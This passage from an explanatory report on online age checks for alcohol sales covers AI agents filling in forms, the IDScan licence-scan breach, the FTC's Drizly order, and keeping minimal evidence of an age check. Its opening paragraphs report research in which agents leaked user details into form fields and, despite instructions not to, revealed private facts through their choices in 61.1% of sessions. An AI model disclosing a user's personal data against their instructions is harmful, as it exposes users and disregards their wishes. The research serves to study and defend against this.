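This defence has a serious weakness for age checks. It never empties a required field, because the form would then fail. In one task, GPT-5.4 put an employer's name and a job title into a required field, and the filter did not remove them. A wine shop that marks "upload your ID" as required would get the scan in the same way. To prevent this, the filter would have to check whether the seller is entitled to the data, as well as whether the form requires it.

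The check also comes after the agent has read the sensitive material. The researchers point out that asking the user to approve the finished form has the same weakness, and that users may approve a form that already looks complete. Keeping identity documents where the agent can't open them and letting it request a proof from the user's wallet is safer. When the researchers gave agents all the information an ordinary form required, the agents completed 83.3% of the tasks and disclosed nothing unauthorised.

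The evidence is limited because all the people and websites were invented, none of the tasks included an age check, and the developers have since released newer models. The researchers also tested the pre-submission check with only three models and one framework.

Filtering form fields also misses what an agent reveals by clicking. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents learn a private fact on one website and then complete a task on another, where one option matched the fact and a general option worked equally well. Although the user had told them not to reveal personal details to any website, agents that knew the fact chose the matching option in 61.1% of sessions. If a wine shop's sign-up page listed clubs for nurses and teachers beside a general one, an agent could reveal its user's job by choosing the matching club.

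### 153 million licences for sale

Data that a seller or its supplier has stored can also leak without an agent's involvement. In September 2026, a dark web marketplace called Nexus was selling access to more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences. The identity verification firm IDScan then confirmed a breach of its cloud platform, as Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*. The firm said an intruder may have copied names and the numbers of licences or other government IDs. It learned of the breach around the day a journalist reported it, and it didn't say how many customers were affected.

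*153 Million Driver License Images Offered on Dark Web* (Arghire, 2026) reports an FBI investigation. The total may be higher than 153 million, since *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* (McConvey, 2026) gives a figure of 170 million documents.

Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) describes intruders who watched new scans arrive for more than a year. If that account is accurate, deleting every scan after a day would have protected people whose scans were gone before the intruders got in, but only a check that never created an image would have protected people who showed a licence during that year.

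A breach on this scale also weakens other sellers' checks. A teenager or fraudster who buys a stolen scan can upload it to any shop that accepts pictures of licences, so the scans that shop collects become weaker evidence of its customers' ages.

The European Data Protection Board warned that breaches "should be expected" as more companies have to check ages. It also said that security measures can't replace the principle of necessity.

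### What Drizly kept

In 2020, an intruder stole data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an American marketplace through which local shops sold alcohol for delivery. The FTC's *Complaint* traces the theft to an executive's access to Drizly's code, which the company granted for a one-day event in 2018 and never revoked. The executive's account had a seven-character password that he also used elsewhere. The intruder got in with login details from an unrelated breach, found the keys to Drizly's database stored with the code, and copied the customer records. Drizly learned of the theft from media reports and social media.

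Drizly's database held names, addresses, phone numbers, locations and order histories. It also held data the company had bought on customers' income, marital status, ethnicity, children and home value, none of which helps to decide whether someone may buy wine. The FTC's list doesn't mention images of ID documents, so a seller can avoid storing licences and still hold far too much personal data. The agency also alleged that Drizly had no policy for finding and deleting personal data it no longer needed.

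The FTC's *Decision and Order* required Drizly to destroy data that it wasn't using to provide its services. The company also had to publish a schedule stating why it collects each type of data, why it needs to keep it and when it will delete it. The schedule could not allow indefinite storage. Drizly accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the allegations.

Khan (2022), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan Joined by Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, called limits on collection and retention a critical tool against the risks of data breaches. Such limits would have left this intruder much less data to steal, though they wouldn't have prevented the break-in. A second login step probably would have prevented it, according to the complaint.

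### Keeping evidence without the document

The Drizly order lets the company keep data it would otherwise have to delete if its contracts require it to keep records showing that the shops complied with liquor rules. A shop that deletes everything can't show that it checked anyone's age. An English seller that relies on the due diligence defence has to prove what it did, and section 186 of the Licensing Act gives prosecutors twelve months to begin a case.

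The European Data Protection Board recommends considering a "no-log policy", under which nobody keeps the personal data used in an age check afterwards, but it also wants authorities to be able to audit the system. A shop can meet both aims by discarding the data used in the check, such as a document or a face scan, and keeping a short record of the outcome.

| | Image of a driving licence | Signed result, time and order number |
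|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Someone supplied a picture of this licence | A named service confirmed "over 18" for this order |
| Whether the check came before the sale | Only if the shop's own file records are accurate | Yes, if the signature covers the time and the order number |
| Whether the person checked was the buyer | Not by itself | Only as reliably as the service linked the proof to the person |
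| If someone questions the result | An investigator can look at the picture again | An investigator has to ask the service how it checks |
| If a thief copies it | The thief has a name, address, photograph and licence number | The thief learns that an adult placed a particular order |

The image's one real advantage is that someone can re-examine it. If the licence was an obvious fake, the picture will show that the shop should have noticed. But a good fake may still look genuine, because an investigator can't check a hologram or read a chip from a photograph. With a signed result, the investigator has to rely on the service's certification and audits, so a shop should use a service that has both.

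The short record is more useful if it also names the method, such as "live face comparison", because a buyer could still get a valid result by using an older sister's phone. A shop that receives a zero-knowledge proof can store it with the challenge the shop issued, so that an investigator can verify the proof again without learning the buyer's birth date.

For a single order in England, the shop could keep this record for twelve months, plus a few weeks in case a prosecution began near the deadline, and then delete it. The shop may have to keep the order itself longer for tax, but the tax office doesn't need the age check. If a January check covers a monthly case of wine, the period starts at the last delivery it covers. The shop doesn't need this record for a refused order, because there is no sale to defend.

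The agent's own records could undermine these limits on data collection. Many agents work by taking screenshots. If one takes a screenshot while the user's licence is open, the platform may store the image that the shop and the age-check service avoided keeping. Detailed logs help settle disputes about what an agent did, but the platform should stop recording when the age check begins and log only whether the order could continue.
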